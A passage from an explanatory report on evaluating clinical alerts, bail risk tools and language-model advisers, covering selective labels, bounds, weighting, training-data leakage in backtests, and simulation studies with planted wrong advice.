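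Brown and colleagues used records of several hundred thousand emergency visits in Boston and Nashville to study whether hiding a model's doubtful predictions from clinicians would improve decisions. The records could not show how a clinician would have reacted to a prediction, so the researchers simulated one using rules based partly on earlier research about alerts. The simulated clinician accepted a prediction only if it predicted a worse outcome than the clinician expected. It always accepted such predictions for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint, and accepted them 20% of the time for everyone else.

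They also tried other values for the 20%, but more records of this kind could not have shown which value was right. They present the method as a way to screen ideas before a trial. The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom Niemiec quotes, similarly considers retrospective studies in general to be a source of hypotheses and often a best-case scenario.

### Subtracting what staff already do

Records can still set an upper limit on the alert's benefit, because they show which patients the staff noticed without it. Suppose the hospital runs the alert on last year's records for 1,000 patients. As before, 50 of them deteriorated and the alert catches 40. Staff had called a doctor early for 30 of the 50, including 28 of the 40 that the alert catches.

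| Of last year's 50 patients who deteriorated | Alert fires | Alert does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff called early | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Staff did not call early | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The alert can therefore add at most 12 patients to those staff already catch. The figure assumed in the first section was 15, but the hospital can't know the true overlap in advance, and a difference of three patients could easily arise by chance in samples this small. If the alert again fires for 135 patients, that is about 11 alerts for each patient it could add.

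This calculation depends on when the alert fired. If it fired two hours before staff called a doctor, it might have brought that call forward, so the alert could also help some of the 28. An alert two hours after the call would have given staff no new information, but it would still be included as a success in a simple count of hits. The hospital therefore has to compare the time of each alert with the time of the staff's response.

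Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues made this comparison for the Epic model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of these stays (4.9%). In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal definition. The researchers treated the first such order as a sign that staff had recognised the problem, and calculated the model's accuracy with three cut-off times.

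| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the definition and before staff's first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, and a positive predictive value of 5% is about what the hospital would get by picking patients at random. The model seems to have mainly identified patients staff were already treating.

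Some of the drop may have other causes, since earlier predictions are based on less data and a doctor can order a blood culture without suspecting sepsis. Even so, a hospital that saw only the first row would expect far more help from the model than one that saw the last row.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

The invented hospital at least knows what happened to each patient under the care they received, but courts often know less. Suppose officials released 80 of 100 defendants before trial and detained the other 20. Eight of the 80 reoffended, but nobody knows how many of the 20 would have done so if released. If a new tool would release all 100, the number reoffending could be anywhere from eight, if none of the 20 would reoffend, to 28, if all of them would.

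This is the selective labels problem. In machine learning, a "label" is the outcome a model tries to predict, and here past decisions determined which labels exist. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits two 2017 papers with stating the problem formally, although econometricians had studied similar gaps in data for decades. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives other examples. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital may observe some outcomes only in patients it treats or continues to follow.

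Eight of the 80 defendants whom officials released reoffended, which is 10%. If the 20 detained defendants would have reoffended at the same rate, the total would be ten in 100. But officials presumably detained the 20 because they seemed more dangerous, and ten is too low if that judgment was right. If officials detained people for bad reasons, ten could be about right or even too high.

A milder version of the problem can affect the hospital. If a nurse notices early that a patient is at risk and the doctor's treatment keeps him from deteriorating, the records would count him among the 950 who stayed well. An alert that correctly fired for him would then look like a false alarm.

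### Bounds

The safest response is to report the whole range, from the number of bad outcomes in the records to that number plus every case with a missing outcome. This range, 8 to 28, requires no assumption about why officials detained anyone.

A range this wide can still settle some decisions. A court that would tolerate 30 reoffenders in 100 could release everyone without further study, and one that would tolerate only five could reject the idea. A court with a limit of 15 couldn't decide from the records alone. *Hidden Tails* (2026) ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost, as a way to choose which to collect next.

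Bounds can also help compare two decision policies, because missing outcomes that affect both equally cancel out. In 943 hearings in the Dane County bail trial, for example, the judge decided without seeing the risk assessment, as in ordinary court records, but a computer calculated it anyway. The assessment recommended release on a signature in 599 of these hearings, and the judge demanded cash in 89 of those 599.

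Nobody can observe how those 89 people would have behaved if released on a signature. They make up 9.4% of the hearings, so the difference between the assessment's error rate and the judges' could shift by up to 9.4 percentage points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues still concluded that mechanically following the assessment would be worse than the judges' decisions if needless cash bail counts as a serious mistake.

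Liu, Molinari and Velez take this approach further with a test for whether the existing algorithm could be among the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, whatever the missing outcomes are. When the test rules this out, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups they compare and no less fair. Their result applies when accuracy is measured by the rate of wrong decisions, and fairness by how similar the two groups' rates of receiving each decision are.

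### Comparing lenient and strict officials

The range narrows if some officials release more people than others and cases reach them roughly at random. Suppose the 80 people released and the eight who reoffended are averages for two officials who each heard 100 cases. The strict one released 70 people, of whom four reoffended, and the lenient one released 90, of whom 12 reoffended.

Because cases were assigned to the officials at random, the two sets of defendants should be similar, apart from sampling error. The lenient official's cases then show that if everyone were released, between 12 and 22 of every 100 defendants would reoffend, a range half as wide as the original.

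Some researchers go further and extrapolate. The lenient official released 20 more people than the strict one and had eight more reoffenders, a rate of 40%. If the ten people whom even the lenient official detained also reoffended at that rate, the total would be 16. The total would be higher if those ten were the most dangerous, as the official presumably believed.

The same data can test a tool that is stricter than the lenient official. The researcher takes the 90 people whom that official released and lets the tool choose 20 of them to detain. Every outcome among the remaining 70 is on record. If two of them reoffended, compared with four of those the strict official released, the tool chose better at the same release rate. However, this test cannot show what would happen if the tool released someone whom the lenient official had detained.

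All these comparisons assume that cases reach officials at random and that an official affects reoffending only through the decision to release. If the lenient official also imposed curfews, for example, the comparison would mix the effect of curfews with that of release. The extrapolation and its 40% rate also assume that the lenient official would release everyone the strict one would. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for missing outcomes when they built an algorithm. The corrected algorithm predicted misconduct more accurately than an uncorrected one, so selective labels can damage the tool as well as its evaluation.

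### Weighting

Inverse-probability weighting gives a single estimate instead of a range. The idea is to let each person whose outcome is on record also stand in for similar people whose outcome is missing. For a proposed decision policy π, the formula is:

estimated average outcome = (1/n) × Σ 1[Dᵢ = π(Xᵢ)] × Yᵢ / p(Dᵢ | Xᵢ)

Here n is the number of past cases, and Σ means adding over all of them. Xᵢ is what the records contain about case i, Dᵢ is the decision officials made, and Yᵢ is the outcome, with 1 for reoffending. The term 1[Dᵢ = π(Xᵢ)] equals 1 if the officials did what the new policy would do and 0 otherwise. The term p(Dᵢ | Xᵢ) is the probability that officials make that decision in cases with the same recorded facts.

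Suppose 60 of the 100 defendants had no earlier conviction. Officials released all of them, and three reoffended. The other 40 had a conviction. Officials released 20 of these, and five reoffended. Released people with no conviction get a weight of 1/1 = 1. Those with a conviction get a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, because each also represents one detained person. The estimated reoffending rate under a policy of releasing everyone is (3 × 1 + 5 × 2)/100, or 13%.

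This estimate depends on two assumptions, which Liu, Molinari and Velez also need for their own weighted estimator. The first, called "selection on observables", is that among people with the same recorded facts, those whom officials detained would have been as likely to reoffend, if released, as those whom they did release. If officials detained the 20 for making threats in court that nobody recorded, the true figure could be well above 13.

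The other assumption is "strict overlap", which requires officials to have had a reasonable chance of choosing the proposed action in every kind of case. Suppose ten of the 40 people with a conviction faced a charge of serious violence, and officials detained all ten. Their probability of release is zero, so the formula would need a weight of 1/0, which is undefined.

No released person can represent these ten, but the researcher can estimate the number of reoffenders among the other 90. Officials released 20 of the 30 remaining people with a conviction, so each of the five reoffenders among those 20 gets a weight of 1.5, and the estimated total is 3 + 7.5 = 10.5. The researcher can only bound the number of reoffenders among the last ten between zero and ten, so the total for all 100 lies between 10.5 and 20.5.

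Weighting becomes unreliable even before the probability reaches zero. If officials had released one of the ten, that person would have a weight of 10, and the estimate would rise by ten percentage points if he reoffended. This makes new tools hard to evaluate, because they can improve decisions only where they depart from past practice, and the further they depart, the fewer past cases there are to learn from. If doctors at the hospital have never moved an apparently well patient to intensive care, its records can't show what would happen if an alert led them to do so.

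### The New York bail simulation

The best-known forecast of this kind concerned bail in New York City. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on cases the city's courts heard between 2008 and 2013, using only information that judges had at the bail hearing. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a rule that detained the defendants with the highest predicted risk.

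They forecast that the rule could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In these figures, "crime" meant failing to appear in court, which was the risk that New York law required judges to consider.

The simulated rule would have released some people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues faced the problem of selective labels: they couldn't observe what those people would have done if released. For the main forecast, they filled in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. Like weighting, this assumes that the jailed and released defendants didn't differ in ways the records missed. They also compared lenient and strict judges. Starting with the people lenient judges had released, they used the model to select additional people to detain. This would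 have prevented more crime than stricter judges did for the same increase in detention.

The second test is more convincing than the first because it uses outcomes that happened. But it covers only rules stricter than the lenient judges. The forecast of 41.9% fewer people in jail depends on releasing people whom judges detained, so it needs the stronger assumption.

The simulation also left out the judges, since Kleinberg and colleagues estimated what would happen if the algorithm decided who went to jail. In effect, they set D(1) equal to the algorithm's choice. The effect of a risk score that only advises a judge depends on how the judge uses it, and in the Dane County trial, judges who received one did not make significantly fewer mistakes. The New York forecast is best understood as an estimate of how much the judges' decisions could be improved. The court records contained no data on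 how much of that improvement advice could achieve.

### When the model has already seen the answer

When researchers test a language model on past decisions, which they call a backtest, its training data may already include the outcomes. This problem, called temporal leakage, mostly did not affect older risk scores. Suppose a ministry gives an AI adviser the facts available in March 2024 to see what it predicts. If the developer trained the model on text from 2025, the model may reproduce what that text says happened instead of predicting it.

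The obvious precaution is to test a model only on events after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data are supposed to end. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that developers publish cutoffs as guidance for users and do not guarantee them. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it did not know when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it produced the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues could not rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit as early as October.

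Leakage can also come from how researchers select cases. In 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 was an open question. If a model tested in 2025 has access to the date, it can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and researchers could not yet have scored a yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another had answers that could be inferred in a similar way.

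If the model can search the web, restricting results to old pages does not fully keep out later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began. The search engine seems to have used later knowledge to rank the pages, even though the pages themselves may have been old. Historical figures can also be revised. The energy company Enron revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many financial databases no longer show the original numbers.

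A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, since a model that remembers answers should do better on the older ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check does not work. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions and would have failed the check.

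A model legitimately has more information about the period close to its cutoff, and that information gets steadily more out of date. Leakage and recent information both improve scores on older questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that researchers cannot separate the two effects using the forecasts and outcomes alone, however many questions they add.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose a model scores 0.15 on events before its training cutoff. If no information about the outcomes had leaked into its training data, it might still have scored 0.15, or it might have scored 0.25.

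Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort the score considerably. Let b be the Brier score that the model would have achieved honestly, and let w be how far the leaked information moves its forecast towards the true outcome, from 0 for not at all to 1 for all the way. The remaining error is (1 − w)² × b, so leakage improves the score by:

b − (1 − w)² × b = b × w × (2 − w)

Suppose that, without leakage, the forecast for an event that did happen is 30%, so b is 0.7², or 0.49. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score falls to about 0.12. That is 75% of the improvement that perfect memory would give. The formula also implies that leakage matters most for outcomes that were hard to foresee.

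To test these ideas, Zhang and Stadie deliberately introduced leakage. They further trained two copies of one model on news-style documents that were identical except that one copy's documents stated how events turned out. The documents covered 988 forecasting questions, and the number of documents that gave away the outcome varied at random between questions. One such document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 improved it by about 0.04, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth.

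Zhang and Stadie recommend measuring leakage against an outside reference, either the training cutoff date or a second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the training data, whereas memorised outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in scores there suggests leakage. If the second model's scores change over time as the first model's would without leakage, the researcher can subtract that change and treat the remainder as leakage.

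When they applied these methods to leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage, a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. But only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff, and the drop was smaller and not significant in a comparison with models from other companies. Five models had looked suspicious on the simple check, but none showed significant leakage when compared with a matched model. These negative results are weak evidence that the models were free of leakage, because the method could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.10, and the leakage they had planted themselves averaged 0.024 per question.

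All of this evidence comes from forecasting questions on public events, so it applies better to some kinds of decision support than others. A hospital's private records are much less likely to be in a model's training data than court rulings, published case reports or news. Overlap with training data is probably the biggest problem for testing an adviser on public policy, because the past crises a ministry would most like to use tend to be both surprising and heavily reported.

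*The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends using only documents published before the date of each test decision and making the model cite evidence from before that date. These precautions limit what the model reads during the test but don't remove what it learned in training. The model's release date is a firmer limit on that knowledge than its stated training cutoff, because a developer can't train a released model on later events without changing it. But a ministry that tests its adviser only on cases decided after the release has to wait for those decisions, and so loses much of the speed that makes past data attractive.

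## How does a prospective simulation with human decision-makers work?

A hospital can simulate nurses' work to find out how they would respond to an alert they have never seen, which past records cannot show. It prepares a set of constructed patients, has nurses care for them on a mock ward or on a screen, shows the alert to some of the nurses, and records which patients each nurse calls a doctor for. Researchers can use much the same procedure with judges, caseworkers or officials rehearsing a crisis. They can also replace the participants with simulated users (programs that stand in for people), but then they don't observe any human decisions.

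In the first section's notation, a simulation measures D(1) and D(0) but not Y, because there is no patient. Lyell, Lustig and colleagues, in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, therefore suggest comparing the decisions with a standard such as a clinical guideline.

### Planning the test

The planners start with one decision and the people responsible for it. Lyell and colleagues point out that a radiologist who reads an X-ray has to report what the image shows, while a general physician has to diagnose the patient and choose a treatment, so the same software could help one and not the other. For the invented ward, the decision is whether to call a doctor early, and the participants should be ward nurses.

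Researchers next choose the cases, which they usually adapt from real records. The cases should range from easy to hard because a tool can improve decisions in some and worsen them in others. For *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) wanted difficult decisions about badly injured children. They applied statistical models to five years of records from a US children's hospital to estimate each child's chance of receiving a blood transfusion or brain surgery, and 28 cases had a borderline risk.

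The researchers then needed a correct answer for each case. Whether a child had received blood was a poor guide, because doctors often transfuse unnecessarily and some patients bleed to death before a transfusion. Two physicians judged each chart independently, and the researchers dropped the four cases on which the physicians disagreed. They chose 12 of the remaining 24. For each of the two treatments, three children had needed it and three had not. A hospital that tested its alert only on borderline patients like these would probably overestimate how often advice matters, so it should include some obvious cases.

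Some cases must come with misleading advice. The planners can use mistakes the tool made on old records or write their own, as long as the mistakes are believable. Lyell and colleagues wrote plausible but false X-ray findings. Mastrianni's group gave wrong recommendations only for decisions that the statistical models also rated as borderline. For the ward alert, the simulation needs both alerts that fire for stable patients and alerts that fail to fire for patients who are getting worse.

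A nurse who has already judged a patient will remember him, so she cannot judge him again with the alert on. Lyell and colleagues solved this by giving each of 34 medical students nine different cases, with three randomly assigned to correct advice, three to incorrect advice and three to none. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues instead randomly split 92 physicians into a group that could use GPT-4 and a group that could not. Testing everyone under every condition requires fewer people, because each person's decisions with the AI can be compared with their own decisions without it. Using separate groups prevents habits picked up with the AI from affecting the cases without it.

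The order of the cases also matters. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), physicians in a simulated intensive care unit always received safe advice on the first patient so that they would start with some trust in the AI.

Researchers have to choose their measures before anyone takes part. Goh and colleagues asked physicians about treatment plans, which rarely have one right answer, so five people, mostly outside experts, agreed on a list of points that would earn credit in each case. The researchers tested the lists on pilot groups and calculated that they needed at least 84 physicians. The graders did not know which physicians had used GPT-4.

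A hospital deciding whether to use the alert needs pass marks, because a difference between the two groups doesn't show whether the alert is good enough to use. For example, it might require nurses to call a doctor for at least 70% of the deteriorating patients the alert flags whom they would otherwise miss. It might also require that when the alert wrongly fails to fire, nurses call a doctor at most five percentage points less often than nurses working without it. If the hospital chose these figures after seeing the results, it could easily choose ones that the alert had already met.

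### Joint Activity Testing

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, have been developing a version of this procedure, called Joint Activity Testing, since 2020. They measure how well a person and a tool work together as the cases become more challenging. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* explains that they plot performance against challenge and look for brittleness, a point at which performance collapses. The Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory's *Concepts & Methods* adds that the researchers designed the approach to help testers extrapolate beyond the cases they tried. A hospital will eventually meet patients whose cases are harder than any in its simulation, and a steep decline in performance on the hardest test cases suggests that the person and tool may do badly with those patients.

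Their largest published test, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Most of the laboratory's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants. The researchers recruited the larger group by connecting the study to a course, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

Each participant played the part of a nurse monitoring patients remotely. They looked at ten past intensive-care patients on a screen that displayed vital signs, laboratory results and basic personal details, and they rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. A good participant would be very concerned about the patients heading for an emergency and not very concerned about the others. There were four conditions:

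- no AI
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- annotations that marked the data most relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading, according to the researchers' own account in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

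A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers measured changes in concern as a percentage of the gap that participants saw between emergency and non-emergency patients without AI. Suppose that, without AI, the average rating is 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of three points. The table shows an emergency patient's rating if a strongly correct prediction improves it by 60% of that gap and if a strongly misleading one worsens it by 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges.

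| Prediction for an emergency patient | Average concern |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| Strongly correct | 8.8 |
| Strongly misleading | 3.8 |
| Strongly correct for nine patients, strongly misleading for one | 8.3 |

When the prediction is misleading, participants worry less about a patient in danger than they normally would about a patient who is fine. A hospital that looked only at the average in the last row would see concern about emergency patients rise from 7.0 to 8.3 and conclude that the predictions were a clear success, even though one patient in ten would be worse off than without the tool.

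Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would also have missed the problem, because their strengths seemed complementary and a planner might have expected the nurses to catch the algorithm's mistakes. The algorithm did badly on some cases that unaided participants found easy. When participants saw misleading predictions for those cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong.

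Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the marked data contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that the bar overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. Annotations without a prediction helped and harmed in the same pattern as predictions did, but to a lesser degree. Hospitals therefore should not assume that listing the reasons for an alert makes it safe.

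The large sample makes the general pattern convincing for nursing students. The study included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show whether experienced staff resist bad predictions better. The researchers did adjust for clinical experience, and they argue from other studies that years of experience do not reliably protect against bad predictions. The test used only ten patients, so the results for the most correct and most misleading predictions must also depend on a few cases.

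The researchers conclude that evaluations must, at a minimum, test people and AI together and cover the whole range from strong to weak AI performance (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025). Both requirements follow from the results. The researchers go further in AI Frontiers, calling joint testing the only reliable way at present to predict a tool's real-world impact. Their experiment cannot support that claim, because it did not compare the simulated decisions with decisions on a ward.

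### How realistic does it have to be?

Simulations differ greatly in how much of the job they reproduce.

| Study | Participants | What they worked with | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 92 physicians | Written cases, revealed in stages | Whatever mistakes GPT-4 made |
| Ohio State University | 462 nursing students and nurses | Past patients' data on a screen | Predictions from very good to very misleading |
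| Mastrianni and colleagues | 35 trauma care providers | Filmed cases with a countdown clock | 3 of 12 recommendations |
| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive-care physicians | A mannequin, a paper chart, a monitor and a staged nurse | 2 of 6 recommendations |

Goh and colleagues' trial used written cases, the least lifelike of the simulations. Physicians had an hour for up to five cases, for which residents received $100 and senior physicians $200. New facts arrived in stages, as they do in practice, and physicians could not change earlier answers. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gain was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The GPT-4 group also took about two minutes longer per case.

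The scoring may have favoured the GPT-4 group, because graders gave credit for good suggestions but took nothing off for bad ones, so a physician could gain by pasting in a long list. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), the journal version of the trial, adjusts for the length of the answers. This reduced the gain to 3.7 points, which was still significant. A separate rating of potential harm found little difference between the groups. Severe harm was possible from 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

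The trial is good evidence that access to GPT-4 improved physicians' written plans on these five cases. It provides little evidence about how they handle bad advice, since the researchers neither planted errors nor separated the cases where GPT-4 was wrong. The gain also does not carry over to every task. In the similar trial of 50 doctors mentioned in the first section, which concerned diagnosis, the model made almost no difference. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, suggests that the task, the information available or the scoring could explain why the results differed, and treats both trials as only indirect evidence about surgical care.

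Mastrianni and colleagues added time pressure. Participants watched a video in which a voice read out the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings, next to a monitor showing the child's vital signs. The recordings lasted 91 seconds on average, and participants then had 30 seconds to decide which treatments the child needed. Some cases had no AI, some had a display that summarised the facts as they arrived, and some had the same display plus recommendations at the end. The "AI" was a script whose recommendations were right 75% of the time. The researchers wanted enough errors to measure over-reliance but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system.

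With recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone made no significant difference. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between cases with correct and incorrect recommendations, which might suggest that incorrect recommendations did not mislead these professionals.

The timing suggests a less comforting explanation, which is that advice had few chances to change anyone's mind in the simulation. In 134 of the 408 decisions where a recommendation was due, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. In most of the others, the participant had already chosen an answer and kept it. Participants switched from right to wrong after an incorrect recommendation only twice, and from wrong to right after a correct one 15 times.

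Even the benefit is hard to attribute to the recommendations. Participants settled some answers before the recording ended, while the two displays were still the same, and 64% of these were correct in the cases with recommendations, compared with 55% in those with only the summary. Chance or differences between the cases may therefore have contributed to the overall result. The timed format did show that advice can arrive after people have made up their minds, a practical problem that would have been missed if participants had read the case and the recommendation at leisure.

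Festor and colleagues built the most lifelike setting. Physicians entered a room with a mannequin they could examine, a chart, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. They prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis. A screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, and the physicians could change their own. Two of the six recommendations were dangerously high or low. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

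Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases where the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then used a script to try up to three times to change the physician's mind, which worked 5% of the time.

These physicians resisted bad advice much better than the nursing students had, but the realistic room may not be the reason. They were specialists, they had committed to a dose before seeing the AI's, and the researchers had told them that the AI had not yet been tested prospectively. The AI's errors were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could have inflated the rate at which physicians stopped them. Physicians might have been much less resistant to a recommended dose that was 30% too high.

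The result also depended on the measure. The researchers calculated how far each physician moved from the dose they first chose towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (adopting the AI's dose), and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. A hospital that had not chosen its main measure in advance could present either result as the experiment's main finding.

In a staged room, researchers can watch people as well as record their answers. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed data from 19 of the physicians, who wore eye-tracking glasses. The physicians looked at the AI's screen an average of 962 times per scenario when its advice was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the four explanations displayed with it, though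 the sample was too small to rule out some increase for the explanations. Physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at it, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

Nagendran and colleagues note that even in this room, the physicians could not observe a patient over several hours or discuss the case with a full team. They also had no time pressure, so the filmed cases were closer to an emergency in that respect. A simulation can therefore be realistic in some ways and not others, and more realism is not always better. Adding the missing features would make it nearly impossible to give every physician the same experience, and the researchers would need far more participants to detect an effect. The hospital should focus on reproducing the conditions that could change the decision being studied. For a ward alert, interruptions and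 several patients at once probably matter more than a convincing mannequin.

### What only a simulation offers

On the invented ward, about ten patients in every 1,000 deteriorate without the alert firing. To observe nurses' decisions about 200 such patients, the hospital would have to wait for about 20,000 admissions. In a simulation, 40 nurses could each see five such patients in an afternoon. Planners can include any rare and dangerous event in a simulation as often as they need.

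In a simulation, researchers can also plant errors, which it would be unethical to do with real patients, and they know which advice is wrong. On a real ward, people may need days to establish that an alert was false, and sometimes they never find out.

Another advantage is that 40 nurses can judge the same patient, 20 with the alert and 20 without. If the hospital assigned the nurses at random, the difference between the groups is a fair estimate of the alert's effect on decisions about that patient. The hospital can therefore analyze the results case by case.

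Finally, the hospital can change the display and run the test again without putting anyone at risk. In AI Frontiers, Morey, Rayo and Woods warn that fixing each failure the test uncovers doesn't show that the tool is safe, because every test misses some weaknesses and a fix can create new ones. They recommend concentrating on whether staff can notice and recover from errors nobody anticipated. They also concede that joint testing is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data, and requires considerable expertise.

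### Correcting for planted errors

A third of the recommendations in the intensive-care simulation were unsafe, and half of the advice in Lyell and colleagues' X-ray study was wrong. No hospital would knowingly buy a tool with error rates that high, so a sceptic could reasonably argue that the overall averages don't predict results after deployment.

Researchers plant so many errors to save time. If 5% of the advice is wrong, collecting 200 responses to wrong advice takes 4,000 decisions. If a third is wrong, it takes 600. They can correct for the difference afterwards by keeping the results for right and wrong advice apart and recombining them in the proportions expected in use. This is called reweighting. If e is the share of advice that will be wrong in use, then:

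expected result = (1 − e) × result with right advice + e × result with wrong advice

The medical students in the X-ray study diagnosed 60% of cases correctly without AI, 81% with correct advice and 49% with incorrect advice. The formula gives:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Expected accuracy | Change from 60% without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the simulation | 65% | +5 points |
| 25% | 73% | +13 points |
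| 10% | 78% | +18 points |
| 5% | 79% | +19 points |

On these figures, the advice would have to be wrong about two thirds of the time before students did better without it. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. At a 10% error rate, the 18-point gain is almost 19 points gained from right advice minus about one point lost to wrong advice. The hospital should look at that one point separately, because it represents patients the tool harmed. If a mistake caused by the AI were more than about 17 times as harmful as one it prevented, the tool would do more harm than good.

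Reweighting can also make a result look worse. Suppose that 5% of the intensive-care AI's recommendations would be unsafe in use, or 50 of every 1,000. If physicians stopped recommendations at the rates Festor and colleagues measured, they would stop about 42 of the unsafe ones and 276 of the 950 safe ones. Only about 13% of the advice they stopped would be unsafe, compared with most of it in the simulation. Stopping safe advice doesn't necessarily hurt the patient, since the physician can choose another good dose, but the hospital would lose much of whatever benefit the AI offered.

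The formula needs an estimate of e, which the hospital can get from its own records or from a silent trial. It also needs to know where the errors fall. Lyell and colleagues assigned wrong advice to cases at random, whereas a real tool tends to fail on particular kinds of patient. Their 49% could be an average of, for example, 60% on easy cases and 38% on hard ones. If the real tool made mistakes only on hard cases, 38% would be the right figure to use. A more careful version therefore divides the cases by difficulty as well as by whether the advice is right:

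expected result = Σ (share of real cases of type k) × (simulated result for type k)

Each type k is one combination of difficulty and correctness. The formula cannot make up for a combination the hospital never simulated, which is another reason to build cases across the whole range.

Reweighting changes the mix of cases but not how people behave. Nurses who notice that a third of the alerts are wrong may become suspicious of all of them. The same nurses might stop checking after months with an alert that is nearly always right. The simulation would then underestimate over-reliance, and reweighting would not reveal it. The bias could be small if participants do not notice the errors, as seems to have happened with many of the nursing students. To find out, the hospital could give one group of nurses wrong advice in a third of cases and another group in a tenth, and compare how both respond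 to the same mistakes. If they respond alike, reweighting is probably safe over that range.

### The ward alert again

From last year's records, the hospital knows that the alert fired for 12 deteriorating patients for whom staff had not called a doctor early. It now needs to know how often nurses would act on such alerts. Suppose it builds simulated patients who resemble those 12, and 40 nurses each see three of them with the alert on. In 90 of the 120 cases, or 75%, the nurse calls a doctor. Applied to the ward, this gives:

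12 × 0.75 = 9 extra patients seen early, per 1,000

The alert's possible benefit has already shrunk by a quarter, and the simulation can't test whether an early call improves the patient's chances. Chance alone gives the 75% estimate a margin of about eight percentage points on either side, so the true number could easily be eight or ten. The margin would be wider if some nurses tend to act on every alert and others on none. The estimate is above the hospital's pass mark of 70%, but the lower end of its range is below it. The hospital should have decided in advance whether the estimate or the lower end had to reach the pass mark.

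If nurses in the simulation also call a doctor for 20% of the stable patients for whom the alert fires, the 95 false alarms on the ward would lead to 19 unnecessary calls, about two for each extra patient seen early. The alert did not fire for two patients whom staff caught last year, so the hospital also has to check whether nurses would still catch them. If the lack of an alert reassured nurses enough that they missed one, the net gain would fall from nine to eight. Suppose the simulation shows no such effect, so the gain remains nine.

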